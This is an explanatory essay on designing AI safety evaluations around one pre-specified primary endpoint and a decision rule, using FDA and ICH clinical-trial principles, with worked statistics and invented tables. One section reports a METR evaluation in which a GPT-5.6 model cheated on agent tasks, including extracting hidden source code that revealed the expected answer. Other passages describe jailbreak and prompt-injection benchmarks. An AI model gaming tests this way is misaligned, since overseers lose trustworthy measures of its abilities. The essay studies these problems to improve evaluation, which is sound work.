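# Designing AI safety evaluations around one primary endpoint and a stated decision rule

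## Endpoints, decision rules and why a table of scores does not settle a decision

An AI safety evaluation tests whether, under stated conditions, an AI system does harm or could help someone do harm. Many evaluations are benchmarks, in which evaluators give a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and count the failures. Others are trials that compare one group of people working with an AI system to another group working without it. Companies run evaluations before they release a model, and governments and outside researchers run their own. Usually somebody then has to use the results to make a decision, such as whether to release the model, add a safeguard or report a danger.

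An endpoint is a precisely defined measurement that a study uses to answer its question. The term comes from clinical trials, where it might mean survival after one year or blood pressure after twelve weeks. A typical endpoint in AI safety is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers in a way graders score as harmful. Most evaluations have several endpoints, which often move in different directions.

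### One table, three verdicts

Suppose a developer wants to replace an old model with a new one and runs both on five safety benchmarks of 500 items each. The figures below are invented and show the percentage of items each model failed on each benchmark, so lower is better.

| Benchmark | Old model | New model | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 12 | 8 | −4 |
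| Gives way to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safety training) | 21 | 15 | −6 |
| Discloses private data | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 6 | 9 | +3 |
| Gives dangerous help with biology | 2 | 4 | +2 |

A product manager can call the new model safer because it does better on three of the five benchmarks and its mean failure rate is 7.8%, against 9.2% for the old one. A biosecurity specialist can call it less safe because its rate of dangerous help with biology has doubled, and one such answer could do more damage than many leaked phone numbers. A reviewer can call the result mixed because nobody knows how many blocked jailbreaks make up for one dangerous biology answer. Everyone's arithmetic is correct, but they disagree about which measurements count and how much. Nobody settled that before the results came in, so each of them can choose the weighting that supports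 the verdict they prefer.

An average weights each kind of harm by the number of benchmarks for it on the list, so it is not a neutral way to combine the scores. If the developer had run five near-identical biology sets instead of one, the mean would have been 6.0% for the old model and 6.1% for the new, and the verdict would have flipped with no change in either model. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, measured this effect on real data. They collected 5,371 scores that developers had published, covering 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks. They then added copies of some benchmarks with the scores unchanged. Under equal weighting, the complete copies changed a model's rank by 1.95 places on average. That is a small shift among 354 configurations, but the copies contained no new information. Developers also report different benchmarks, so only 10.3% of the cells in Lin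 and Lin's table contain a score.

Published safety reports contain similar results. OpenAI described the safety performance of both versions of GPT-5.1 as comparable to that of their GPT-5 predecessors, and in the next paragraph of its report noted light regressions in one version on harassment, hateful language and disallowed sexual content. Both statements can be true, but whether they amount to "as safe as before" depends on how large a regression "comparable" allows, and a reader can check that only against a number OpenAI chose beforehand. OpenAI uses the phrase "primary metric" in this report, and again for the later GPT-5.6, to mean the score it computes in each category (whether the output avoids what its policy disallows), not one category on which the release depends.

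### Primary, secondary and exploratory endpoints

Drug regulators faced this problem decades ago, because a drug can lower blood pressure, leave survival unchanged and cause headaches. Their standard answer is in a guideline from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), which works out common requirements for drug approval in Europe, Japan and the United States. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published it as *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998). E9 calls primary endpoints "primary variables" and states, "There should generally be only one primary variable."

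The FDA later expanded on this in FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), which sorts endpoints into three levels. Carried over to AI evaluation, they are:

- **Primary endpoint:** the one endpoint on which the study's main conclusion rests. The evaluators fix it in advance, and by E9's standard it should be the measurement that gives the most relevant and convincing evidence on the study's main objective.
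- **Secondary endpoint:** an endpoint that the evaluators also name in advance, and which adds to or qualifies the main conclusion but cannot replace it. In the FDA's scheme, researchers formally test secondary endpoints only after the primary one has shown an effect.
- **Exploratory endpoint:** any other measurement. Evaluators report it to suggest hypotheses for later work and draw no conclusions from it.

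E9 applies the same distinction to whole studies. In a confirmatory trial, the researchers state a hypothesis first and then test it. In an exploratory trial, they may choose the hypothesis after seeing the data, and the result then cannot serve as formal proof. One trial can have both confirmatory and exploratory parts, as long as the protocol (the plan written before the trial begins) separates them.

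A primary endpoint needs an exact definition as well as a name, because the same name can cover different measurements. FDA's E9 gives the example of mortality, which researchers can measure as the share of patients alive on a certain date or by comparing the overall pattern of survival over time. "Harmful compliance" is just as ambiguous. An evaluator could count a request as a failure if at least one of ten answers is harmful, or could average over the ten, and the first method can give a much higher figure. E9 calls for the exact definition in the protocol. It treats changing the primary variable after researchers have learned which patients got which treatment as almost always unacceptable, because the resulting bias is hard to assess.

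To reach a verdict, a study needs a decision rule as well as an endpoint. A decision rule (also called a decision criterion) is a statement, written before anyone sees the data, of which results lead to which verdict. Given the results in the invented table, the developer would release the new model under the rule "release the new model if harmful compliance falls by at least three points", but not under the rule "release it only if dangerous help with biology stays at or below 3%". People should argue about which rule is better, and they can do so before they know which side the results favour. A study with more than one primary endpoint also needs a decision rule. E9 recommends that the protocol state whether success means an effect on any of the endpoints, on some minimum number or on all.

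AI companies have drawn criticism for leaving this step out. In June 2025, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on *AI Lab Watch*, a blog that follows the companies' safety practices, argued that companies usually do not explain why their results indicate safety, above all on biological and cyber threats. Another post, *New website analyzing AI companies model evals*, examines OpenAI's model o3. OpenAI had concluded that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and so still short of its high-risk threshold. Of the four biology tests it reported, the model did well on one, which OpenAI described as close to saturation (so easy for current models that it hardly separates them), and matched or beat human experts on the other three. The post objects that OpenAI did not say how it got from these scores to its conclusion,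 or what scores would have changed its mind. It interprets the same four results as evidence of a dangerous capability.

### False positives, false negatives, power and confidence intervals

A decision rule has to account for chance, because a benchmark is a sample. Five hundred jailbreaks stand in for all the jailbreaks that people might try, and another five hundred would give somewhat different scores. Statisticians usually begin with a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. For one row of the table, the null hypothesis is that the two models fail equally often on all requests of that kind. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value falls below a threshold, they reject the null hypothesis.

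The procedure can go wrong in two ways. A false positive (Type I error) is a finding of an effect that does not exist. Researchers conventionally limit its probability to 5% in a test that looks for differences in both directions, which leaves 2.5% for a false finding in the favourable direction. A false negative (Type II error) is a failure to find an effect that does exist, and FDA's E9 gives 10% to 20% as the conventional limit on its probability. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists, so it is conventionally 80% to 90%.

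Low power is easy to overlook. In the invented table, bad answers in biology double from 10 in 500 to 20 in 500. If the true rates were 2% and 4%, a comparison of this size would detect the difference only about 46% of the time. FDA points out in its 2022 guidance that failing to reject a null hypothesis does not make it true, and the sample may have been too small.

A confidence interval gives more information than a yes-or-no answer. It is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. Treating the two models' answers as independent samples gives an interval for the change on jailbreaks from a fall of 10.7 points to a fall of 1.3, so the improvement is probably real. For biology, the interval runs from a fall of 0.1 points to a rise of 4.1. That range includes both no change and a tripling of the rate,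 so the biosecurity specialist still has reason for concern.

Differences of two or three points are common in published comparisons, and many are too small for the test to show which model is better. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 pairs of models from a leaderboard. For every pair that differed by two points or less, and for four of the ten pairs that differed by two to five points, there were too few questions to establish which model was better.

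### How more endpoints make a false finding more likely

The 2.5% risk of a false conclusion applies to one endpoint. When a study has several endpoints and success on any of them would count, the overall risk is higher because each test adds another chance of a false conclusion. This is called multiplicity.

Suppose the new model is no better than the old one on any endpoint. With one endpoint, the chance of correctly finding no improvement is 0.975. With two independent endpoints, the chance of being right on both is 0.975 × 0.975, or about 0.95, so the chance of at least one false improvement is about 5%. With n independent endpoints, that chance is 1 − 0.975ⁿ.

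| Independent endpoints | Chance of at least one false favourable finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 2 | about 5% |
| 3 | about 7% |
| 5 | about 12% |
| 10 | about 22% |

The FDA's guidance gives the figures for two, three and ten endpoints, and the row for five follows from the same formula. An evaluator who counts either a deterioration or an improvement as a finding has a 5% chance of a false positive on each endpoint, and about a 23% chance of at least one across five endpoints.

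Endpoints that tend to rise and fall together inflate the risk less. Comparisons among four models illustrate this, because the six pairwise tests overlap, with each model appearing in three of them. If each test has a 5% risk of a false claim, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) puts the chance of at least one false claim at up to 26% if the tests were independent, but at about 19% in a simulation.

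Multiplicity can arise even when a study has one measurement. The FDA's examples are several doses, time points or subgroups of patients, any one of which might produce the successful result. An AI evaluator can choose among prompt wordings, languages, sampling settings and graders, and reporting the most favorable combination creates the same problem.

Having several ways to reach a favourable verdict raises the risk of reaching one by chance. Extra measurements don't add to this risk as long as no conclusion depends on them. A single primary endpoint leaves only one way to reach a favourable verdict, which removes most of the need for statistical correction. Requiring success on every endpoint also leaves only one way, but it reduces statistical power. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect on each of two independent endpoints has only a 64% chance of detecting both.

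### How far the comparison with drug trials holds

The AI evaluations most like drug trials are trials of uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. Both kinds of trial assign people to groups at random, so the same statistics apply. Uplift trials have no settled standards yet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines, including that the abstract should state whether the trial aimed to show superiority, non-inferiority (being no worse) or equivalence, or was only exploratory. It also recommends requiring a p-value below 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. Nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow these guidelines turn out better.

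The main part of the comparison holds for benchmarks. The data are noisy, there are many outcomes, and the organisation running the test often has a stake in the result. Under these conditions, choosing the endpoint after seeing the results can mislead, in AI evaluations as in drug trials.

A developer can often rerun a benchmark overnight, whereas a failed drug trial may be impossible to run again. This makes it practical to explore on one set of items and confirm on a fresh one. Rerunning the same items provides much less evidence. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model has deteriorated, explains why using the extreme case in which every rerun gives identical answers. Suppose two models disagree on eight questions and the new one is right on six of them. If the models were equally good, a split at least that favourable to the new one would occur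 about 14% of the time. Ten identical runs turn six against two into 60 against 20, and an analyst who mistakenly counts all 80 as separate evidence gets a probability below one in 100,000, even though the repeats added no information. Easy reruns also tempt people to stop at a run whose score they like, because scores can vary. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.6 report that its evaluations are subject to some variation.

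AI systems also change faster than drugs do. E9 recommends a primary variable that researchers already know from earlier studies, and it describes exploratory trials that lead up to confirmatory ones. An AI developer may replace a model before a careful trial of it is over, and a benchmark with a long record may already be too easy to be useful. The verdict applies only to the version that evaluators tested, but they can reuse the endpoint definition and the decision rule for the next version.

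Drug trials and AI safety evaluations differ most in what their designers hope to show. A drug company tries to show that a benefit is present, and regulators guard against its finding one by luck. A safety evaluator often hopes to show that a danger is absent, and a small or clumsy test is the easiest kind to pass. FDA's E9 recognizes this difficulty in drug trials. It expects the primary variable to measure benefit in most trials, though it allows a safety variable in that role. It also says that the range of possible adverse effects is very large, that unforeseeable ones are always possible, and that a false negative is usually the greater worry when assessing harms. It therefore treats conclusive evidence on a drug's safety as the exception in confirmatory trials. A single primary endpoint can support a specific claim, such as that the harmful-compliance rate has fallen by three points,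 but not the claim that a model is safe, because that claim also covers harms that nobody thought to measure.

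## Choosing the primary endpoint

### From the decision to the measurement

It is better to write down the decision first, then the claim that would justify it, and then look for the measurement that bears most directly on that claim. Evaluators often start instead with the benchmarks they already have, and end up answering whatever question those benchmarks can answer. ICH's E9(R1) *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) requires the same order in drug trials. Researchers start with the trial's objective, define the exact quantity they want to estimate, and only then choose the data and the statistical method. The addendum warns against letting the choice of data determine the question.

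The developer in the invented table must decide whether to release a new model. As the three verdicts on that table showed, "the new model is safer" is too vague to justify the release. A usable claim would be that people who try published jailbreaks on the new model, with its release filters on, get harmful answers less often than they do from the old model. That claim corresponds to one of the table's five rows. Because it specifies the filters, a developer who ran the jailbreaks without them could see that they had measured a different system. A different decision would need its own endpoint. If the developer were deciding whether to publish the model's weights, which would let anyone remove the filters, the claim would have to be about what the model can do with no safeguards.

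For trials with human participants, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template sentence for stating the study's claim. It has blanks for the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the effect size with its confidence interval, the human outcome, the comparison group and the period, and it ends with a limit on how far the finding generalises. According to the paper, a claim that doesn't fit this template is a sign of overclaiming. Evaluators can fill in everything except the result before the study starts, to check whether the study could support the claim they want to make.

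### The five attributes of an estimand

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. ICH distinguishes it from the estimator (the method of calculation) and the estimate (the resulting number). The addendum defines an estimand by five attributes, which carry over to AI evaluation as follows, with the developer's jailbreak claim as the example.

| Attribute | In an AI evaluation | Example |
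|---|---|---|
| Treatment and comparison | The system: model version, scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), safeguards on or off | New model with release filters on, against the old model as now deployed |
| Population | The tasks or requests to which the result should apply | Harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks published before a set date |
| Variable | The score for each item | 1 if any of five answers meets the written criteria for harm, otherwise 0 |
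| Irregular events | Refusals, crashes, timeouts, cheating, judge failures | A refusal scores 0; evaluators repeat a run that times out; a person scores any answer the automated judge cannot |
| Summary | The figure that compares the systems | Difference between the two shares, in percentage points |

Kahan and Jairath (2018), in *Outcome pre-specification requires sufficient detail to guard against outcome switching*, showed how much researchers can still choose later when they name an outcome without these details. They reanalysed TRIGGER, a trial of blood transfusion for patients bleeding from the upper gut. Some hospitals gave a transfusion when a patient's haemoglobin fell below 10 g/dL, and others waited until it fell below 8. The main clinical outcome was "further bleeding", which researchers could define in several ways. They could include bleeding that had never stopped or count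 only bleeding that had restarted, insist on seeing the bleeding directly or accept a doctor's judgement from symptoms, and count cases up to discharge or up to day 28.

Kahan and Jairath analysed the same trial under all eight definitions produced by two options on each of three points. They reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and a lower figure favours waiting. One definition gave 0.94 (p = 0.89), which is practically no evidence of an effect, while another gave 0.23 (p < 0.001). Five of the eight results were statistically significant. The definition that the trial's researchers had specified gave 0.50. This is a retrospective reanalysis of a single trial, and other outcomes may be less sensitive to the choice of definition. Still, a protocol that named only "further bleeding" would have allowed any of the eight.

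Kahan and Jairath suggest depositing the code that turns the raw data into the outcome. This should be easier for a benchmark than for a hospital trial, because benchmark scoring is usually code already.

### Irregular runs and the METR time horizon

The fourth attribute covers what the addendum calls intercurrent events. These happen after treatment begins and either change what a measurement means or prevent it from being made, as when a patient takes a second drug or dies. ICH distinguishes them from missing data, where a meaningful measurement was possible but nobody obtained it. Both kinds occur in AI evaluations. Cheating is something the system did, so the endpoint's definition has to cover how to score it. If an automated judge returns an unreadable verdict, the model's answer still exists and a person can score it, so this is missing data. A refusal is an ordinary good result in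 a test of harmful compliance, but it is an irregular one in a test of dangerous capability because it hides what the model could have done.

The addendum describes five strategies for such events. Applied to an agent that cheats on a task, they would work like this:

| Strategy | Application to cheating |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Ignore the cheating and use the score the run obtained |
| Composite variable | Treat cheating as an outcome in itself, here a failure |
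| Hypothetical | Find the score the agent would have got had it been unable to cheat |
| While on treatment | Score only the work done before the cheating began |
| Principal stratum | Restrict the question to tasks on which the agent would not cheat |

The choice of primary endpoint can decide the result, as it did when METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI agents, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with its standard agent scaffold. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

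| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven full-time working weeks.

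Discarding the awkward runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. It can also distort comparisons. The addendum explains that the patients who have an event on one treatment are often not the ones who would have it on another, so comparing those who remain mixes the effect of the treatment with differences between the patients. Similarly, the tasks on which one model cheats may be unusually hard or unusually leaky, and dropping them changes the test for that model only.

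METR had a rule for scoring cheating before it tested Sol. The rule fixed which figure came first, but METR concluded that none of the three was a "robust measurement" of the model's capabilities. The figures depend on how much cheating METR detected, and METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks also affect how often models cheat. METR still judged that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. An endpoint definition therefore needs a method for detecting cheating as well as a rule for scoring it, and the plan should specify what happens if so many runs are irregular that the answer depends on the rule. AI evaluators can also measure the hypothetical quantity directly by closing the loophole and running the task again, an option that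 drug trials mostly lack.

Irregular runs, such as crashes and empty answers, are a particular danger when an evaluation aims to show that two systems are equally safe. ICH notes that when patients stop their assigned treatment or take another drug, the two groups can look more alike for reasons unrelated to the treatments. A benchmark that scores every crash and empty answer as "safe" has the same flaw, because both models will appear harmless if enough runs crash.

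### Room to move and enough events

An exactly defined primary endpoint can still be a poor choice. It needs to bear on the decision, have room to move up and down, produce enough events to count, be scored reliably, and be backed by evidence that it measures safety rather than general capability.

An endpoint leaves little room to measure differences if most systems already score at the top or bottom of its scale. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models with a well-known jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral character. Eleven models refused every request, so the test could not distinguish between them. When scores were averaged over three different jailbreaks, no model had the maximum score. A pilot run on the old model will usually reveal such a problem before the full evaluation.

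The number of failures limits precision more than the number of items does. If a model fails 12% of 500 items, that is 60 failures, and a drop to 40 is noticeable. If it fails 0.4% of them, that is two failures, and halving the rate leaves one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that existing public benchmarks could be large enough to certify a model against more frequent harms, but are about a thousand times too small for rare ones.

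Evaluators can record more harmful answers by using stronger attacks, sampling more answers per request, switching safeguards off, or pooling several harms into a composite endpoint. Each of these changes the estimand. A rate measured with safeguards off may be the right one for deciding whether to publish weights, but it does not measure how often users will get harmful answers from the product with safeguards on.

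### How reliable automated judges are

Few evaluators can afford to pay people to read thousands of answers, so they generally use a language model or a trained classifier as the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automated scorers with human labels on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. The models were responding to harmful requests with optimised strings of characters added to the end. Human labellers judged the attack successful in 4.2% of one model's responses and 5.0% of the other's, while the automated scorers' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The rate also depended on the cutoff. When a judge rated harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or higher as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

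All eight scorers agreed on 928 of the responses, mostly plain refusals. The other 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes that people had identified. A judge can therefore agree with humans on most answers and still be unreliable on the few that determine the harmful-compliance rate. It can also get the rate about right by accident. OpenAI's Moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 real successes and added 45 false ones. Its total of 58 would give a rate of 5.6%, not far from the human figure of 4.6%, although more than three quarters of its flags were wrong.

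*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results for automated judges. The researchers attacked four open-weight models using five methods and collected 6,642 human labels for the answers. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges they tested did only slightly better than chance on average. This result needs qualifying because people labelled only answers that a first automated judge had flagged as harmful. The study therefore left out the easy refusals, on which judges do well, and cannot show how many harmful answers the first judge missed. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful, or about 22%, though the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped. The researchers also found that attacks which try a prompt thousands of times and keep the best result owe much of their apparent success to the judge's false alarms.

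When two systems are compared, the judge's overall accuracy matters less than whether its error rates are the same on both. Suppose a judge catches a share *s* of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones. If the true harmful-compliance rate is *p*, the measured rate is *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*). When *s* and *f* are the same for both systems, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (*s* − *f*). For any imperfect judge that is better than chance, the measured difference is too small but has the right sign.

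Suppose the true rate of harmful answers falls from 10% with the old model to 8% with the new one, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers from both. It wrongly flags 2% of the old model's harmless answers but 8% of the new model's, perhaps because the new model discusses the topic at length while declining to help. The judge would report 10.8% for the old model and 14.6% for the new one, making an improvement look like a deterioration. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, proves the general result and adds that a larger test set only makes the biased estimate more precise.

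A single agreement figure does not show any of this. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, the judge agreed with human annotators on 90.8% of 500 responses, with 43 false alarms and only three misses. The paper concludes that the true attack success rates are lower than reported and that its method works better than it appears to. The second conclusion holds only if the judge is about equally prone to false alarms with and without the method.

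Repeating the analysis with other judges is a useful check. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) scored its main result with four judges. The three added judges matched the original on 85% to 91% of individual answers, yet the compliance rate stayed between 1.96% and 2.82%. That spread would matter under a rule that requires a rate below 2.5%, but not under one that requires a fall of three points. Judges can also share a bias, so the check does not replace human labels. A sound plan specifies the judge's version, instructions and cutoff. It also has people label a sample of answers from each system without knowing which system produced them, and reports the judge's misses and false alarms separately for each system.

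### Whether a safety score measures safety

A more capable model may do better on a safety benchmark because it understands the questions better, or because it is better at following the required format. It may also do worse, because it can complete harmful tasks that a weaker model bungles. Wang and colleagues investigated this in July 2026 in an audit of four benchmarks for AI agents. They ran each benchmark's official code on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025:

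- **R-Judge:** the model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe.
- **InjecAgent:** the model acts as an agent, and the evaluators count how often it obeys malicious instructions planted in the data it reads.
- **AgentHarm:** the model receives harmful tasks of several steps, and a grader scores how much of each it completes.
- **AgentDojo:** like InjecAgent, this tests resistance to planted instructions, but only five models completed it.

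The researchers measured general capability with MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic and scientific knowledge. For outside comparison, they also tested how well the models did ordinary customer-service tasks, and whether the models resisted jailbreaks and avoided blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios.

A model can outscore some others on R-Judge's headline metric, F1, by labelling every record unsafe. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe records a model catches and the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so such a model would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, would give it 0.5, the same as random guessing. Before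 adopting an endpoint, evaluators can calculate in a few minutes what a system would score by always refusing, always complying or always giving the same label.

The R-Judge benchmark's correlation with capability depended on how Wang and colleagues scored it. Balanced accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.71 with MMLU (1 would mean the same order of models, 0 no relation). Specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe, had a correlation of only 0.16. It may therefore be impossible to say whether a benchmark measures capability without first choosing a score.

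The benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score, but it was second from bottom on InjecAgent and recognised only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which may have helped a weak model. Wang and colleagues conclude that a developer can't substitute one benchmark for another as a general measure of safety. They don't conclude that any of the benchmarks is invalid, since each tests different behaviour. The strongest support for any of them was a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test after adjustment for capability, with a wide 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure harmful compliance, so the correlation suggests only that AgentHarm measures that behaviour.

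InjecAgent also shows why the endpoint definition should cover irregular runs. Its robustness score counts only valid outputs, whose share ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models. If a model with 38.7% valid outputs resisted 80% of the attacks in those outputs, its robustness over all items would be 31% if invalid outputs counted as failures and 92% if they counted as resistance.

The audit is exploratory, as its authors acknowledge. They ran each model once on each benchmark, planned later stages after seeing earlier results, and had too few models to detect moderate correlations. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared when the sample grew to 18. Newer models may also behave differently.

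A broader study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, supports this. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and tested whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models similarly. Capability benchmarks consistently did, but benchmarks for refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection often did not, and some correlations were near or below zero. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported bias score, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Its questions describe ambiguous situations in which the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model can miss that through prejudice or poor reasoning. Pairs of benchmarks that used a language model as judge also tended to agree more than pairs that shared a concept, so their agreement may come partly from the scoring method.

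Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between tests does not prove that they are poorly constructed, because a concept such as bias may have several independent parts. This is a reason to define the primary endpoint narrowly. A second test can confirm a measurement of "harmful compliance with jailbroken requests", but two sound tests of "safety" may disagree because they measure different parts of it.

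### Benchmarks as surrogate endpoints

The decision to release or withhold a model depends on the risk of harms such as fraud, break-ins or deaths, and a benchmark stands in for those harms. In medicine, a measurement that stands in for the outcome of interest is called a surrogate endpoint. Cancer researchers often measure how long patients live before their tumours grow, because measuring overall survival takes years. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017), in *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints*, give speed as the main reason for using surrogates and report that they correlate poorly with survival. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) notes that many drugs with early FDA approval based on surrogate evidence did not gain full approval after trials with clinical endpoints.

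A surrogate can fail even when it predicts the outcome well from one patient to the next. Patients whose tumours shrink may live longer, but a drug that shrinks tumours may not lengthen anyone's life. To guide a decision about an intervention, changes in the surrogate must predict changes in the real outcome across interventions of that kind. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, calls this trial-level surrogacy and applies it to companies that use offline tests to choose changes to AI products. Companies usually check that a judge agrees with people about single answers, or that a benchmark ranks models as people would. Neither check shows that improving the score improves results for users. To learn that, a company needs a set of past changes for which it has measured both the score and the result in use.

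Such evidence is hard to obtain even for ordinary products. In Schultzberg's worked example, test scores explain 60% of the variation in real outcomes, but sampling noise makes the figure look like 24% unless an analyst corrects for it. When he applied his method to 183 experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive, the relationship was weak despite precise measurements, and under his rule, every change went to a live trial. He also warns that a company that acts on test scores alone stops collecting the outcomes that would show if the scores no longer predict anything. He proposes continuing to send a random share of changes to a live trial.

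In AI safety, the corresponding question is whether reducing harmful compliance reduces actual harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, criticizes treating measures such as refusal rates as real-world outcomes, since halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. A developer could train a model to refuse the benchmark's phrasing without stopping determined users. For common harms such as fraud, researchers could in principle compare changes in scores with changes in reported abuse, but no such record exists for catastrophes.

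The case for a surrogate endpoint is strongest when the outcome it stands in for is too rare or too terrible to wait for. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out this argument for Google DeepMind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They propose working out how someone could cause severe harm with a model, testing for the capabilities this would require, and fixing in advance the score at which safeguards become necessary. A low score then supports the claim that the model cannot provide the help needed to cause that harm.

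That argument requires only that the capability be necessary for the harm and that the test would have found the capability if it existed. This is weaker than trial-level surrogacy, which requires harm to rise and fall with the score. Still, both conditions can fail. An attacker might find a route that the test does not cover. Shah and colleagues point out that an attacker might also put in far more effort than the testers did, so they suggest giving safeguard testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work. The argument also applies only to low scores, because a high score shows that one obstacle to harm has gone, but not how likely the harm has become.

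Evaluators can often choose among several endpoints, some of which measure the risk more directly than others. For biological weapons, written questions about laboratory methods are cheap and yield hundreds of scored answers, but a model may answer them correctly without being able to guide a beginner through the work. A trial in which novices attempt the laboratory work measures the risk much more directly, but it costs more and may produce only a handful of successes. The more direct measure should be primary if the study can record enough events to support a conclusion. If it can't, the evaluators can make the written test primary, provided that they word the conclusion as a claim about written answers and say what evidence connects those answers to laboratory work.

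## Assigning roles to the other measures

Suppose the developer in the invented table makes the jailbreak rate the primary endpoint. A colleague may reasonably ask why the other four rows, such as dangerous answers about biology, should count for less. The developer could require improvement on several endpoints, accept improvement on any one of them, merge them into a single score, or keep one primary endpoint and give the others limited roles. The choice affects how often the developer will approve a model that is no better or reject a model that is better.

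### Requiring every success or accepting any

Endpoints are co-primary when the study succeeds only if all of them do. In the FDA's example, a migraine drug counts as effective only if it increases both the share of patients free of headache two hours after a dose and the share free of their most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light. A developer might similarly require a new filter to reduce both jailbreaks and obedience to instructions planted in web pages, because attackers would use whichever attack still worked.

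Co-primary endpoints avoid multiplicity but reduce power. In the FDA's example, two independent endpoints with 80% power each leave a 64% chance of success on both. Raising the power to 90% on each endpoint raises that chance to 81%, but takes about a third more patients or test items. The loss is smaller if the endpoints tend to rise and fall together. Some statisticians have suggested offsetting this loss by testing each endpoint at 6% or 7% instead of 5%. The FDA rejects this because it would weaken the evidence on features that everyone has agreed are critical. It also advises caution about using more than two co-primary endpoints.

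If one test run can show both results, evaluators can combine them into a single endpoint. For example, a run could count as a success only if the agent finished the user's task and ignored the planted instruction. The FDA calls this a multi-component endpoint. It needs only one statistical test, and it can be more efficient than two co-primary endpoints when the components tend to improve together in the same patient (here, the same run).

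With alternative primary endpoints, success on any one is enough. The FDA's example is a burn treatment that might close wounds faster or reduce scarring. Either benefit would be worthwhile, and nobody knows beforehand which to expect. Having more than one way to succeed creates the multiplicity problem, so each endpoint is usually tested at a stricter level. The table below compares the rules for two independent endpoints, each with 80% power when tested alone.

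| Rule for success | Chance of success if neither endpoint truly improves | Chance of success if both do |
|---|---|---|
| One endpoint only | 2.5% | 80% |
| Both must succeed | 0.06% | 64% |
| Either may succeed, no correction | 4.9% | 96% |
| Either may succeed, each tested at half the usual level | 2.5% | 92% |

The 0.06% figure can understate the risk of a false positive. If one endpoint truly improves and the other doesn't, the chance of wrongly finding success on both can be as high as 2.5%. Accepting success on either endpoint supports a weaker claim, though it can look attractive even after correction. For example, a developer whose filter succeeds only against planted instructions can't advertise it as resistant to jailbreaks.

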